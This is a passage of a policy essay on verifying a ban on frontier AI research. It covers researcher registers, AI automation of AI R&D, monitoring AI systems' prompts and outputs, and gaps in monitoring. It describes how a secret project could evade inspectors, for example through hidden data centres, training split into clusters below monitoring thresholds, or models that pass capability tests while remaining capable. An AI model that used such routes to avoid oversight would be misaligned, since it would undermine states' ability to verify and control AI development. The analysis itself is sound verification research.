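Reviewers can judge a finished result more easily than a plan, so a review before publication might catch some of what registration misses. It would not catch a method that a company used but never published. The patent precedent is also weaker than it looks, because inventors already send their applications to a government office, while programmers can post code online without sending it to anyone first.

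Sarbanes-Oxley, the precedent for the compliance statements, makes top executives answer for the whole company. Ordinary employees sign the compliance statements, but they can vouch only for what they see. Suppose 12 of Harbour Street's 140 employees are running a banned project. If managers choose the five signatories, they can pick people who don't know about it and will sign in good faith. If inspectors instead draw the five names at random, there is about a 37% chance that at least one works on the project and has to lie or refuse to sign. As with interviews, inspectors need a staff list to draw names at random.

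Monitoring software on work devices would not record what Lindqvist did on her own computer at home. Controlled workplaces would keep her from using a personal device during working hours. Scher would add the methods companies use to catch employees with second jobs, such as records of network activity and door badge use. Those records would show when she was at work, but she could still test an idea in the evening on a friend's chips.

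Together, these duties could make declared researchers hard to employ. A company with only a few employees might decide that hiring Lindqvist was not worth the cost of a secured room and outside inspectors. That would give her another reason not to declare herself and would work against the November agreement's aim of keeping such people in peaceful jobs.

### How much research a ban would stop

Scher estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, with tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. This holds only while people, not AI systems, do most of the research.

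The paper includes an informal guess that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. Scher calls this guess speculative, and very little supports it. Scher gives reasons to expect a fall, including fear of punishment, social stigma and the loss of investment, and cites a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin on whether punishment deters crime, but none of this shows how far effort would fall. Scher offers no calculation, survey of AI researchers or figures from earlier bans on research, and does not define effort, which could mean people, hours or money.

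The difference between 1% and 10% of full research effort matters a great deal. If better algorithms currently cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year, and the rate of progress is proportional to effort, then a tenfold saving takes about 2 years at full effort, 21 years at 10%, and 210 years at 1%. Progress might well fall less than effort does, because researchers in a crowded field partly duplicate each other's work.

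If the guess is roughly right, many of the people who continued doing banned research would be missing from the register. Those who stopped would mostly be people willing to obey a rule to declare themselves, so inspectors would spend much of their time monitoring people who had already given up the work.

### When AI systems do the research

Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A register of people would then cover less and less of the work.

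The most detailed evidence since June is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

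The size of the speed-up is uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

Taken at face value, the figures mean that the pace has doubled and that AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. A headcount would miss this, because a laboratory with the same speedup from AI could report 45 specialists in two successive years.

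*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. A list of Anthropic's researchers would therefore have covered the people closely involved in 99% of the work in March, but only 74% in August.

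The imbalance could become much greater. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems matched human experts and cost as much to run as they do today, a single frontier developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues also cite tentative projections that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects.

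Automation also makes changes in headcount harder to interpret. If inspectors asked why the number of specialists at Harbour Street had fallen from 45 to 12, the laboratory could reply, perhaps truthfully, that AI systems had taken over their work.

A real secret project would also need fewer people, which would make exposure less likely. If each insider has a 1% chance of reporting the project, cutting the team from 12 to 3 lowers the chance of exposure from about 11% to 3%.

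People still matter for work that requires judgement. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a new research direction is similar because nobody can check the answer automatically. For now, a short register of the people who decide what to try next might be more useful than a long one that includes every engineer who writes code.

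That advantage may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. States might therefore not know when the people on a register are no longer essential. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

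Anthropic also voluntarily gave an outside body, METR, access to information about its staff. The evaluators saw staffing data and employee surveys and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. An international inspector could hardly work under that condition, because other states would need to see the evidence for an accusation.

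### Monitoring AI systems instead of people

Scher argues that automation also helps verification, because monitoring AI systems intensively raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. If inspectors read everything Lindqvist wrote at work, they would intrude on her privacy and might discourage her from criticising her employer or her government. An AI agent that runs experiments overnight has no comparable claim to privacy. MIRI highlights automated reviews that would pass a case to a person only when needed, so inspectors would not have to read everything.

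However, monitoring AI systems also means monitoring the people who use them. Scher's version would scan users' prompts as well as the models' output. If Lindqvist discussed her ideas with an AI system all day, its records might reveal more about her thinking than a log of the programs she opened. The objection is therefore stronger for systems that researchers talk to than for agents that work alone.

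A more serious difficulty is that inspectors can scan only the chips they know about. AI systems are trivial to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for verification. Once AI systems can do the research without human experts, inspectors can no longer hope to discover a secret data centre by noticing its staff.

Monitoring of known chips can also miss large projects split into small parts. According to MIRI's summary, a 2026 paper by Robi Rahman finds that a developer could train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP on less than $4 billion of hardware, divided into clusters too small to trigger monitoring. The November agreement would ban training above one hundredth of that amount of computation. The cost of the hardware would deter most people but might not deter a government.

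Scher would also try to prevent the creation and spread of AI systems that can do research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. It might also require chips to run only models on an approved list. But Scher acknowledges that nobody can currently establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a model could pass the tests and still be capable of banned research. The closest precedent for the approved list is the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

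### Reporting people and AI systems together

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring another kind of report, in which companies would tell governments and outside auditors what fraction of their research contributions comes from AI systems. Companies would also report how they divide research spending between human staff, computing for experiments and computing for AI systems that do research. These indicators would not identify anyone, and Chan and colleagues propose them to detect a sudden acceleration of AI progress, not as part of a ban.

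*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) deals with a different gap, the conditions under which states should relax limits on AI. Drafters would need similar conditions for ending the monitoring of people who had declared themselves. Otherwise Lindqvist could still be monitored long after AI systems had made her skills irrelevant to a secret project.

The indicators that Chan and colleagues propose could make an aggregate headcount useful for longer. Suppose Harbour Street reports 45 specialists and 600 chips running AI researchers in one year, then 12 specialists and 3,000 such chips in the next. If the laboratory says that AI researchers replaced the missing specialists, inspectors can check that explanation against its chip records. If the number of chips had stayed at 600, inspectors would have more reason to ask where the other 33 people went.
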